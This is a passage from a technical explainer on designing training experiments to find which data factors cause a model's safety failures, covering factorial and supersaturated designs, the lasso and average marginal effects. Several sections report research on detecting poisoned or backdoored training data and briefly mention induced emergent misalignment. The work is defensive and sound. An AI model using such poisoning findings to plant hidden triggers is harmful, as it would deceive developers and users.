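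MAGIC, a method that Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, estimates how a particular training run would have ended if an example had counted slightly less, with the starting weights and the order of the data held fixed. It is a form of unrolled differentiation, which treats the final model as a function of how much each training example counted and calculates the derivative through the steps of training. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as near-optimal. According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, unrolled differentiation tends to outperform influence functions in experiments but takes more compute.

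This target is difficult because a single run can be extremely sensitive to small changes. Rounding differences alone moved disclosure by as much as 66 points in the Countdown experiments, and removing data disturbs training far more than rounding does. How "the same run" would have ended without a factor may therefore depend largely on chance. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so it may also poorly predict the effect of removing a factor completely.

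Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose the opposite approach. They treat each trained model as a random draw and ask how the data affect the whole distribution of outcomes. They define the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be a change in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

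In a simple regression task, the choice of measure affected which example ranked as most influential. Removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also predicted which examples to remove to reduce the variance in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and retraining confirmed their predictions. They use the same idea to explain why attribution methods often fail to predict what happens when researchers remove one example and retrain. Removing one example changes the distribution so little that the result of a single retraining is mostly noise, so a poor match needn't mean that the method is wrong.

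These are very small models, but the spread could matter for safety too. Suppose a developer can release a model only if its failure rate is below 25%, and the recipe averages 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about 11% of runs will exceed the limit. A factor that doubled the standard deviation would raise this to about 27%, even if its main effect on the average were zero. With 12 runs at each setting of the factor, a standard test would detect this doubling only about 60% of the time.

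*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of how an average can hide differences between runs. Removing one training example always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. A developer who retrains once is better off removing the first, since removing the second will probably make no difference, but a developer who trains many models and keeps the best is better off removing the second.

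Their alternative, f-influence, measures how easily someone could tell from a model's results whether certain data were in its training set. Describing this normally takes a whole curve, which shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Panda and colleagues prove that when training consists of many similar steps, the curve approaches one described by a single number, μ, which is the distance between two normal distributions in standard deviations. For factor C in the worked example, μ would be 6/4 = 1.5 if the failure rates were normally distributed. Someone who knew the average failure rates with and without C, and guessed from one run's failure rate whether C was present, would then be wrong about 23% of the time.

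Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run by comparing the gradients of batches with and without the data in question. On a small image classifier, three established methods scored an example very differently depending on whether it came before or after one other example in training. f-INE's selections were much more consistent across runs. On Llama-3.1-8B, it identified poisoned examples that steered the opinions the model expressed. But all its measurements come from one training run, so it may miss differences that appear only between runs, such as those in disclosure.

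For a developer who will retrain anyway, the recipe's average score is usually the best target. It is also what a factor's main effect measures, and estimating it requires the fewest assumptions about how a single run behaves.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer divides n runs evenly, half with a factor and half without. If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs, each half has an average with variance σ²/(n/2) = 2σ²/n. The difference between the averages has twice this variance, 4σ²/n, so

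standard error = 2σ/√n

The power of an experiment is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. At the 5% level, the estimated effect has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true effect must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, or δ = 2.8 × 2σ/√n. Solving for n gives

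n = (5.6σ/δ)² ≈ 31σ²/δ²

For factor C, with σ = 4 and δ = 6, this gives 14 runs. If σ were 17 points, slightly less than the spread in disclosure in the main Countdown experiment, detecting even a 10-point effect would take about 90 runs. The formula assumes σ is known. If the developer has to estimate it from the same runs, a small experiment needs a few more.

By the same formula, 24 runs with σ = 4 give 80% power to detect any single effect of at least 4.6 points, which includes the effects of all three active factors. With σ = 17, the effect would have to be at least 19 points, so the team would probably miss even factor A. These figures apply to one factor chosen in advance, and testing 40 factors at once requires a stricter threshold.

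### Repeats, new combinations and shared seeds

The formula still applies when the runs in each half differ, if the other factors vary evenly across both halves. The standard error of a main effect is then 2σ/√n whether the team repeats a few combinations or trains a new one each time. New combinations have the advantage of averaging the effect over different settings of the other factors, as the definition of a main effect requires, and they help to distinguish the factors from one another. Fraser and colleagues describe a similar choice between testing five models once and testing one model five times, and ask reviewers to bear in mind what each option costs.

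Some repeats are still useful because they measure σ directly. Without them, the team has to estimate σ from the variation that the fitted factors leave unexplained, which also includes interactions and any causes missing from the list. But a few repeats of one recipe give only a rough estimate. If the rates are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ is about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate with four runs, and about 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20. An estimate of 4 points from four runs would be compatible with a true value from about 2 to 15 points. Repeating several combinations and pooling the results, as a replicated factorial study does, gives a better estimate if σ is similar for all of them. It may differ between recipes, because a failure rate near zero has little room to vary, so giving every recipe in the worked example the same 4 points is a simplification.

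A developer can also use the same seeds for different recipes in the hope that some of the luck cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between two runs that share a seed, the variance of the difference between them is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

Sharing seeds would halve the variance, and therefore the number of runs needed, if ρ were 0.5, but it would reduce neither if ρ were 0. The rounding experiment suggests that ρ can be close to zero, since runs with the same seed and the same data still ended far apart.

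Feng and colleagues used matching seeds in the anchoring experiments, which allows a rough check of whether sharing seeds reduces noise. The reported confidence interval for the difference in solve rate between anchored and unanchored runs is about as wide as one would expect from unrelated runs. They also compared anchoring that covered only failed responses with anchoring that covered all responses, and the interval for that difference is about a third narrower than one would expect from unrelated runs. Sharing seeds may therefore help when training is stable and the recipes are similar, but these figures are for the solve rate, and the results for disclosure could differ.

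Sharing seeds takes almost no extra effort, so it is reasonable to try as long as each seed occurs equally often with and without every factor. Using one seed for all 24 runs would be a mistake, because a factor could have an effect with that seed that it doesn't have on average, and the results wouldn't show this. For the same reason, runs meant to confirm a suspected factor should use fresh seeds.

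## Which combinations of factors should be trained?

In the worked example, testing the 40 candidate factors by removing them one at a time takes 41 runs, one with the full recipe and one without each factor. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 percentage points. With this much noise, about five of the 37 harmless factors would appear to add at least 6 points, which is the true effect of factor C.

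The 40 estimates also share an error, because they all use the same run of the full recipe. If that run came out 4 points too high by chance, every removal would appear to help by an extra 4 points. Each of the other 40 runs contributes to only one estimate, which is a poor use of an expensive training run.

### Changing half the factors in every run

The team could instead train 24 runs, each with a different half of the factors, so that every factor is present in 12 runs and absent in 12. The table showing which factors are present in each run is called the design. The team then estimates each factor's effect as the difference between two averages of 12 runs, with a standard error of 4 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 1.6 points. All 24 runs contribute to all 40 estimates. To reach the same precision by removing one factor at a time, the team would need 7 runs without each factor and 42 runs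 of the full recipe, or 322 in total.

The standard error of 1.6 points is correct only if the analysis accounts for the other active factors. If it doesn't, their effects act as extra noise. A factor that adds δ points in half of the runs contributes a variance of δ²/4, so A, B and C contribute 25, 16 and 9. With the 16 from run-to-run variation, the total is 66. If the team chose the combinations at random and only compared averages, the estimate for a harmless factor would have a variance of 66/12 + 66/12 = 11 and a standard error of about 3.3 points.

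The difference matters because there are 37 harmless factors. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the largest of the 37 estimated effects will typically be about 2.4 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 3.3 points, that is about 8 points, the same as the true effect of B. With a standard error of 1.6 points, it is about 4 points, which is less than the effect of C. The team therefore needs an analysis, such as sparse regression, that can work out which factors to account for.

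Changing many factors at once goes against the common advice, given by Fraser and colleagues among others, to change only one variable at a time in safety experiments. They give the example of comparing two fine-tuning datasets of different sizes. Training on the larger one also takes more steps, so either the content or the extra steps could explain a difference in safety. A balanced design protects against such confusion between listed factors, because runs with a given factor and runs without it include each of the other factors about equally often. If switching a factor off always shrinks the dataset, neither a balanced design nor changing one factor at a time can separate the factor's effect from the effect of dataset size, so the team needs matched replacements either way.

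Removing one factor from the full recipe has the advantage of measuring what the developer would gain by removing that factor from the actual model. Runs with half the factors present would fail about 16% of the time on average, and a factor could have a different effect in them than in a model that fails 28% of the time.

### Three factors in four runs

Three on/off factors have eight possible combinations, and a fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset of them. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) shows how to build one with four runs. The first two columns of the design list all four combinations of two factors, with −1 for absent and +1 for present, and the column for the third factor is the product of those two. The table shows this design for factors A, B and C of the worked example, with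 the other 37 absent. Its last column gives the true average failure rate of each combination.

| Run | A | B | C = A × B | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 10% |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 12% |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 14% |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 28% |

Comparing the runs with and without each factor gives

effect of A = (14 + 28)/2 − (10 + 12)/2 = 10

effect of B = (12 + 28)/2 − (10 + 14)/2 = 8

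effect of C = (10 + 28)/2 − (12 + 14)/2 = 6

All three estimates are correct. In real runs, each would have a standard error of 2 × 4/√4 = 4 points. One run with no factors and three with one factor each would also take four runs, but would give standard errors of 5.7 points.

The calculation gives the right answers only because the effects in the worked example add together. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) defines the size of the interaction as half the difference between the effect of A with B present and its effect with B absent. To estimate it, one multiplies the columns for A and B and compares the runs where the product is +1 with those where it is −1. In this design, that product is the same as the column for C, so the number calculated for C is the effect of C plus the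 interaction of A and B.

Suppose C were harmless and the failure rate without any of the three factors were 10%. If A alone added 4 points, B alone added 2, and both together added 18, the four runs would have the same failure rates as in the table. No analysis of these runs could distinguish the two explanations, and repeating the runs wouldn't help, since both explanations predict the same averages. A run without any of the three factors could distinguish them, because this explanation predicts a failure rate of 10% and the other predicts 4%.

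Two effects are aliased when they always change together in the design, so the team can't distinguish them. Aliased effects can also cancel. If C added 6 points and the interaction of A and B subtracted 6, the estimate for C would be zero and the team would miss its effect.

There is a quick way to find everything that a design of this kind aliases. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of +1s, written I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives

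I = ABC

and multiplying this by A, B or C in turn gives

A = BC, B = AC, C = AB

Each main effect is aliased with the interaction of the other two factors. The resolution of the design is the number of letters in the shortest product that equals I, here three, and by convention it is a Roman numeral:

- **Resolution III:** at least one main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction.
- **Resolution IV:** no main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, but some two-factor interactions are aliased with each other. Four factors in eight runs, with D = ABC, is an example.
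- **Resolution V:** main effects and two-factor interactions are all distinguishable from one another, and only more complicated interactions can distort them.

Higher-resolution designs take more runs. According to Woods and Lewis, experimenters looking for a few important factors among many mostly use resolution III designs and rely on interactions being smaller than main effects. The evidence Woods and Lewis cite for smaller interactions comes from physical experiments, so it is an assumption that the same holds when the factors are properties of training data.

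### Five switches in a small language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V design to test five changes to a language model of about 51 million parameters. The factors were architecture and optimiser choices rather than properties of the training data, and the outcome was loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text. The study still shows how such a design works when every run is a training run.

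The five switches were:

- **E:** expert layers, in which each token uses only a few of many small sub-networks
- **M:** Muon, a different rule for updating the weights
- **H:** a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with another type of memory
- **S:** extra normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the model
- **G:** a gate on the output of the attention layers

Sengupta trained the 16 of the 32 possible combinations that have an odd number of switches on, each with two random seeds, for a total of 32 runs. A switch's contrast is the average loss of the eight combinations with it on minus the average of the eight with it off. Experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference, with a contrast of +0.002.

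Testing one change at a time would have given a different answer for the gate. When Sengupta added it alone to the plain model, the loss fell by 0.019, about as much as the average gain from normalisation. Averaged across the combinations, the benefit disappeared, but the experiment couldn't show which of the other switches was responsible.

The repeats were important for measuring noise. With a single seed, there were 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate (the overall mean, five main effects and ten two-switch interactions), which left no spare results for estimating run-to-run variation. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. It gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, while the repeated runs gave 0.0036, because Lenth's method had counted real effects as noise. Only experts, Muon and the hybrid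 stood out under the first estimate, but normalisation and several interactions did too under the second. The assumption is more reasonable when only 3 of 40 factors are active, but a team investigating a failure doesn't know in advance how many are.

In a balanced design, 32 runs with a standard deviation of 0.0036 give each contrast a standard error of 2 × 0.0036/√32, or about 0.0013. The contrasts from the two seeds had a correlation of 0.996, but the second seed couldn't resolve the aliasing. Each main effect was aliased with the interaction of the other four switches, and each two-switch interaction with that of the other three. For instance, the contrast of +0.0116 for the gate and Muon could equally come from normalisation, experts and the hybrid acting together. Separating them would require running some of the 16 combinations that Sengupta left out.

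Loss is also much less noisy than most safety scores. The effect of experts was 27 times the standard deviation between runs, whereas the largest effect in the worked example is 2.5 times. An experiment of the same size on a safety failure would give far less certain results.

No published study appears to have varied several data factors in a factorial design and measured a safety outcome. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) comes close. It studied emergent misalignment in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. They trained four models that differed only in the share of pretraining data (32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100%) that was of the type later used to induce misalignment, then fine-tuned each model on a narrow set of such examples. A larger share made the misalignment spread further when the fine-tuning task was hard, but had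 little effect when the task was easy. The effect of one data property therefore depended on another part of training, but the experiment varied only that one property of the pretraining data.

### Plackett-Burman designs

Fractional factorial designs of the kind built above need a number of runs that is a power of two, such as 8 or 16. Plackett-Burman designs also allow other multiples of four, such as 12, 20 and 24, and can test up to one fewer factor than there are runs. In the 12-run version, each of the 11 factors is present in six runs. For any two factors, each of the four combinations of present and absent occurs three times, so the columns are uncorrelated and no factor's main effect distorts the estimate of another's.

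No design can do this for more than 23 factors in 24 runs. Each column is a vector of 24 numbers, and at most 24 such vectors can be at right angles to one another. The column of +1s that represents the overall average is one of them, which leaves 23 for factors.

The worked example has 40 factors, so the smallest Plackett-Burman design that fits has 44 runs. That is only three more than removing one factor at a time, and it would reduce the standard error of each effect from 5.7 points to about 1.2 (2 × 4/√44). The analysis also wouldn't have to assume that only a few factors are active. A developer planning to use 41 runs for single removals should seriously consider this design instead.

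Interactions remain a weakness. In the 12-run design, the estimate of each main effect includes plus or minus one third of each of the 45 two-factor interactions that don't involve that factor. An interaction of 6 points would therefore shift nine main-effect estimates by 2 points each. In the 16-run fractional factorial for 11 factors, the same interaction would shift at most one main-effect estimate, but by the full 6 points. Spreading the distortion makes a single interaction less likely to convincingly implicate the wrong factor, but it also makes the results harder to interpret.

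Spreading also leaves enough information to find some interactions. *Use Factorial Design To Improve Experimental Reproducibility* (2018) explains that if no more than four factors in a 12-run Plackett-Burman design matter, analyzing those factors alone recovers essentially all the important information about them. In its simulated example with six factors, this strategy recovered how the data had been generated reasonably well.

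A team that can shorten its list to 11 factors can instead use its 24 runs to train the 12-run design and a mirror image of each run, with each factor's presence or absence reversed. Two-factor interactions then no longer affect the estimates of the main effects, and the standard error is still 1.6 points.

### Random on/off designs

The simplest way to test 40 factors in 24 runs is to toss a coin for every factor in every run. The correlation between two factors' settings is then zero on average, but typically about 1/√24, or 0.2, in either direction. If a harmless factor has a correlation of 0.2 with factor A, comparing averages will attribute 0.2 × 10 = 2 points of A's effect to the harmless factor. Misattributed effects from A, B and C raise the standard error from 1.6 to 3.3 points.

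Forty factors form 780 pairs, and the largest correlation among them will usually be around 0.67, much higher than for a typical pair. A harmless factor with this correlation to A would appear to add almost 7 points, more than C really does.

In simulations with eight factors and 64 runs, *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) found a mean squared error of 0.16 for a random design and 0.14 for a resolution V fractional factorial. The difference is small, but 64 runs are plenty for eight factors, and the paper notes that careful selection makes more difference when there are fewer runs. It recommends random designs mainly for settings such as biology, where experimenters often can't control the exact combinations. Developers usually can control the combinations in their training datasets, so they have less reason to use a random design.

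### More factors than runs

A design is supersaturated if it has too few runs to estimate the overall average and every main effect separately, such as 24 runs for 40 factors. Some main effects must then distort the estimates of others, even if there are no interactions.

The team can build such a design by cutting a Plackett-Burman design in half. Woods and Lewis take the 12-run version, keep the six runs in which the last factor has the same setting, and drop that factor. This leaves ten factors in six runs, and every pair of columns has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3. Halving a 48-run design in the same way would give the team 24 runs for up to 46 factors.

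Halving a design can give two factors identical columns, so that no method can tell their effects apart. This happened in a much-studied experiment on an epoxy adhesive, which used half of a 28-run design to test 24 factors in 14 runs. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) therefore lists only one of the two factors in its reanalysis. The original analysis selected five factors, and another method in the comparison selected four of those five. The true answer is unknown, so the agreement shows that the result is fairly stable but not that it is right.

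A computer can also search for a good design. It starts with a random table, changes one entry at a time and keeps the changes that reduce the correlations between columns. There is a limit to how far this can go. Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, use a result called the Welch bound, which gives the smallest possible value for the largest correlation. If p is the number of factors and n the number of runs, it is

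√((p − n) / (n(p − 1)))

For 40 factors in 24 runs, this is √(16/(24 × 39)), or about 0.13. If a design came close to this for every pair, a plain comparison of averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for a random design. Avoiding pairs with a correlation of 0.67 matters more than this reduction.

Designs usually aim for small correlations between columns, but the signs of those correlations can matter too. Han and colleagues cite a proof about the lasso, a common form of sparse regression. If the experimenter knows whether each active factor raises or lowers the outcome, the ideal design for the lasso has equal positive correlations between all columns. Such a design doesn't exist for every number of runs and factors, so they search for one that comes close. This could suit a safety investigation in which every suspected factor should raise the failure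 rate if it has any effect. It would be less suitable if some factors, such as the inclusion of careful medical advice, might lower the failure rate.

### How many active factors can a supersaturated design find?

The best-known rules come from *A comparison of design and model selection methods for supersaturated experiments* (Marley and Woods, 2010), which tested these designs by simulation. It recommends fewer than two factors per run and at most one active factor for every three runs. For 24 runs, this means fewer than 48 factors and at most eight active ones. The worked example has 40 factors, three of them active, so it satisfies both rules.

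Marley and Woods simulated 10,000 experiments per setting. In each one, they assigned the active factors to columns at random, added noise and checked which factors the analysis found. The Gauss-Dantzig selector, an analysis method related to the lasso, performed best. The table shows the average share of active factors it found with designs that minimise the correlations between columns. Effect sizes are in units of the standard deviation between identical runs.

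| Design | 3 active, effects of about 10 | 4 or 5 active, effects of about 8 | 6 active, effects of about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 factors, 18 runs | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 24 factors, 14 runs | 98% | 85% | 61% |
| 26 factors, 12 runs | 89% | 65% | 43% |

Finding most of the active factors is easier than finding all of them. With 12 runs and 26 factors, six of them active, the method found the complete set in only 4% of the simulations. When Marley and Woods increased the number of factors to 48 and kept 12 runs, it found less than 61% of the active factors, even in the easier setting where few factors were active.

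The effects in these simulations are very large. In the worked example, A, B and C have effects of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 standard deviations, about a quarter of the sizes in the table. Marley and Woods also simulated some smaller effects, in a setting with nine active factors, five of which had effects of 4 standard deviations. The selector found 55% of these five with 18 runs, 31% with 14 and 23% with 12. Nine active factors break the one-third rule in all three designs, so these figures are too pessimistic for the worked example, but the effects are also larger than A's. So 24 runs may not be enough, even if the design satisfies both rules. Woods and Lewis likewise describe the evidence for supersaturated designs as applying to cases with few active factors and large effects.

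With effects of 6 to 10 standard deviations, noise can explain few of the failures in the table, so most must come from correlations between columns. Marley and Woods found direct evidence of this in the design with 22 factors and 18 runs. For each column, they added up its squared correlations with the other columns. This total had a correlation of 0.98 with how often the analysis missed an active factor in that column. A team that strongly suspects particular factors should therefore assign them to the columns least correlated with the rest.

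*The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments* (Weese, Smucker and Edwards, 2025) tested the same three design sizes with 250 simulated experiments per setting and more methods of analysis. The design with 26 factors and 12 runs again did worst. Results were very similar across three ways of constructing the designs but differed clearly between methods of analysis. One version of the lasso found more of the active factors than any other method, but it also wrongly selected more of the inactive ones. Han and colleagues report a similar problem with 80 factors, five of them active. A standard lasso typically selects about 19, so at least 14 of those are inactive.

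All of these percentages depend on how the researchers tuned their methods. *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities* (2023) shows that even the ranking of designs can depend on how strongly the regression penalises large coefficients and how the analyst chooses that penalty. A team can get more relevant figures by simulating its own experiment before training anything. The simulation needs only the planned design, a plausible standard deviation between runs and a few guesses about how many factors are active and how large their effects are. Thousands of simulated experiments take almost no compute compared with one training run.

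## How can regression find a few causes among more factors than runs?

After training its 24 runs, the team in the worked example has 24 failure rates and a table of which factors were present in each run. Linear regression with 40 factors fits the equation

failure rate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₀x₄₀

which has 41 unknowns, the constant b₀ and one coefficient per factor. Ordinary regression chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured failure rates. With only 24 measurements, infinitely many sets of coefficients will usually make all of these differences zero, so the quality of the fit can't tell the team which set is right.

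The same thing happens in a smaller example without noise. Suppose the failure rate is 4% without factors P, Q and R. A run with P and Q fails 14% of the time, and so does a run with P and R. The two runs give

b_P + b_Q = 10 and b_P + b_R = 10

P could add 10 points while Q and R are harmless, Q and R could add 10 points each while P is harmless, or P could add 4 points and Q and R 6 each. All three explanations fit both runs perfectly. Most people would guess P because a single cause explains both runs, and the lasso formalizes this reasoning.

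### The lasso

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. For n runs with measured failure rates yᵢ and predicted rates ŷᵢ, it minimises

(1/2n) × Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ × Σ|bⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the equation fits, and the second adds a penalty of λ times the total absolute size of the coefficients, excluding the constant b₀. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression, and with a large enough λ every penalized coefficient is zero.

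In the example, the absolute coefficients add up to 10 if P is the only cause, 20 if Q and R are the causes, and 16 for the mixed explanation. The first total is the smallest possible, so with a very small λ the lasso attributes almost all of the 10 points to P and none to Q or R. A penalty on the squared coefficients would instead spread the effect over all three factors, with 6.7 points for P and 3.3 each for Q and R.

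The difference has a geometric explanation. The coefficients that fit both runs form a straight line in three-dimensional space. The points whose absolute values add up to a given total form an octahedron with its six corners on the axes. An octahedron growing from the origin first touches the line at the corner where b_P is 10 and the other two coefficients are zero. The points with a given sum of squares form a sphere, which has no corners, so it usually touches the line where no coefficient is zero. With 40 factors, the equivalent of the octahedron has 80 corners and many edges, and every corner and edge has some coefficients that are exactly zero.

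The lasso favors few causes because of its penalty, not because of the data. If Q and R really added 10 points each, it would still select P, and the team would need another run, such as one with only Q, to discover the mistake.

### Soft thresholding

The effect of the penalty on a single coefficient is easiest to see when all the columns of the design are uncorrelated. Let −1 stand for absent and +1 for present, so that a coefficient is half of the factor's main effect. If ordinary regression would give a factor the coefficient z, the lasso chooses the b that minimises

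½(b − z)² + λ|b|

For positive b, the slope of this expression is b − z + λ, which is zero at b = z − λ. If z is positive but smaller than λ, that point lies below zero, and the minimum is at b = 0. Negative values work the same way, which gives the soft-thresholding rule:

- if z is greater than λ, then b = z − λ
- if z is between −λ and λ, then b = 0
- if z is less than −λ, then b = z + λ

Suppose λ = 2 and ordinary regression correctly estimates factor A's effect at 10 points, so z = 5. The lasso gives b = 3, or 6 points. It moves every main-effect estimate 4 points towards zero, stopping at zero if the estimate is smaller than that. B goes from 8 points to 4, C goes from 6 to 2, and a harmless factor that seemed to add 3 points by chance goes to 0.

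The columns of a real design with 40 factors and 24 runs are correlated, so software applies the rule to one factor at a time. For each factor, it subtracts what the other factors' current coefficients predict from the results and applies the rule to what remains. It cycles through the factors until the coefficients stop changing.

The lasso therefore underestimates the effects it finds, and the underestimate is proportionally largest for small effects. In this example, the estimate for C is only a third of its true effect. A common remedy is to use the lasso only to select factors, then fit an ordinary regression to those factors, which has a unique answer if there are few of them. The refitted effects can be too large, however, because a weak factor is more likely to pass the threshold when noise inflates its estimated effect, and the refit uses the same noisy runs.

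### Datamodels

The first large-scale use of the lasso to connect training data with model behaviour was in image classification. For *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled training photos. For each test photo, they fitted a lasso to predict a network's output from which photos the network was trained on. On new random halves, the predictions correlated with the expected outputs at more than 0.99. For half of the test photos, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training photos made the network's answer wrong.

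The result was surprising evidence for additivity, since a simple sum of individual contributions predicted the outcome of training a deep network. But Ilyas and colleagues had six times as many runs as factors, so they didn't face the worked example's problem of having more factors than runs. They could also train a network in 17 seconds. For their output, they chose the margin between the score for the correct class and the highest score for a wrong one. They wanted an output that varies continuously, because a record of right and wrong answers discards information and suits linear regression poorly. A failure rate over several hundred prompts is closer to a continuous output.

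Researchers have since kept the idea of predicting behaviour from the choice of data but looked for ways to estimate the coefficients with less computation. *DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to select training data, notes that regression on retrained models gives the right coefficients given enough runs, but that the retraining takes a lot of computation. MAGIC, from two of the same researchers, avoids most of this retraining. For a developer who can retrain only a few times and wants to use the lasso on the results, the closest published method is another one, from 2022.

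### Average marginal effects

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, wanted to find the training examples responsible for a particular behaviour using far fewer models than there are examples. They began with a problem that affects any method that removes one thing at a time. In a CIFAR-10 test, they planted 50 poisoned photos that caused a network to misclassify any image with a red square. Removing a random half of the training data had no visible effect on this behaviour, because the remaining poisoned photos were enough to cause it. Each photo's influence, measured with the full dataset, was therefore close to zero, even though the 50 together were the whole cause. Their influence appeared only when the network was trained on subsets of roughly 10 to 50% of the data.

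Lin and colleagues therefore average over subsets of different sizes. Let U(S) be the measured behaviour of a model trained on subset S. To draw a subset, they first choose an inclusion probability p at random, for example from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and then include each example with probability p. The average marginal effect (AME) of example j is

AME = E[U(S with j) − U(S without j)]

where E is the average over subsets S of the other examples. If p is always 0.5, every combination of the other examples is equally likely, and the AME is the same as the main effect. If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the AME is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the contributors.

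The next step is to estimate all the AMEs from one set of models. Coding absent and present as −1 and +1 no longer works when p varies. A run with p = 0.8 includes most of the examples and a run with p = 0.2 few of them, so all the columns rise and fall together. Ordinary coding would also give extra weight to runs with p near 0.5. Lin and colleagues solve both problems by rescaling the entries of the regression table:

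x = 1/(√v × p) if the example is present

x = −1/(√v × (1 − p)) if it is absent

where v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the possible values of p. For the four probabilities above, v is about 5.2 and the entries are:

| Inclusion probability | Entry if present | Entry if absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.19 | −0.55 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | −0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | −1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | −2.19 |

An example that is present when most others are missing thus gets a large entry. The proof that this works has three steps. First, the average entry is zero for every p, because p × 1/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 0. Knowing the other columns therefore doesn't help to predict this one, and with unlimited data each coefficient is simply E[xU]/E[x²]. Second, E[x²] is 1, which is the purpose of v. Third, for a given p, the probability of being present cancels the p in the denominator, and likewise for being absent,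 so

E[xU] = (average U with the example − average U without it)/√v

Averaging over p gives AME/√v. The team can then multiply each coefficient by √v to obtain the AME.

This proof doesn't assume that effects add together. If they interact, the coefficients still equal the average effects with unlimited data, but with limited data the interactions act as extra noise.

### The error bound and the rate

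Lin and colleagues can't train unlimited models, so they estimate the coefficients with the lasso. Let N be the number of candidates, k the number with an AME other than zero, and M the number of models. If M is at least k(1 + log(N/k)), then for a suitable λ the total error of the coefficients (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) is, with high probability, at most

C × √(k log N / M)

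C depends on the range of the column entries and on how certain the bound should be. Training four times as many models halves the bound. For a fixed error, the number of models needed grows in proportion to k log N.

The number of models needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 40 candidates to 1,600 only doubles the number of models, as does doubling the number of active candidates. The best earlier method for Shapley values needed a number of models that grew slightly faster than the number of candidates.

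### Finding poisoned data

Lin and colleagues tested whether the method could find the training data that caused a particular wrong prediction. They used datasets they had poisoned themselves, so they knew the right answers. Precision is the share of selected candidates that were really poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned candidates that the method selected. The numbers of models in the table are calculated from the multiples of k log₂ N that the paper reports.

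| Task and type of poison | Candidates | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos, invisible changes | 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| Photos, red square | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Photos, red square | 49,970 images | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| Handwritten digits, false labels | 3,578 users | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Photos, watermark | 5,025 web sources | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78% |
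| Book reviews, added sentence | 1,000 groups of reviews | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The precision is high partly because of a knockoff filter, which compares each candidate with an artificial copy that can't affect the model. The lasso alone had a precision of 76 to 100%. To save time, the runs in the last two rows continued training the original model instead of starting from scratch. In the first row, each run retrained only the last layer of the network.

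Comparing averages, as in a simple factorial analysis, was less reliable. At the same recall, its precision for the 50 red-square photos was 29%, against 88% for the lasso without the filter. For the book reviews, the figures were 6% and 98%. But comparing averages did better on the invisible changes, with 100% precision against 84%.

Removing photos one at a time also worked poorly. In the task with 20 poisoned photos, Lin and colleagues retrained the network without individual photos, and removing many of the poisoned ones made almost as little difference as removing clean ones. Influence functions ranked only 2 of the 20 poisoned photos among the top 190.

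Another test used a dataset containing three different attacks, each with 20 photos. A detector of unusual data grouped nearly all the poisoned photos with many clean ones. The AME method found the right attack for each wrong prediction, with an average precision of 96 to 97% and a recall of 66 to 90%. A developer investigating one failure needs this ability because a large dataset will contain plenty of suspicious material unrelated to that failure.

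### Groups within groups

The candidates in the last three rows of the table are sources that each contain many examples, like most of the factors in a safety investigation. The method treats a source exactly like a single example, and each run includes or omits the whole source.

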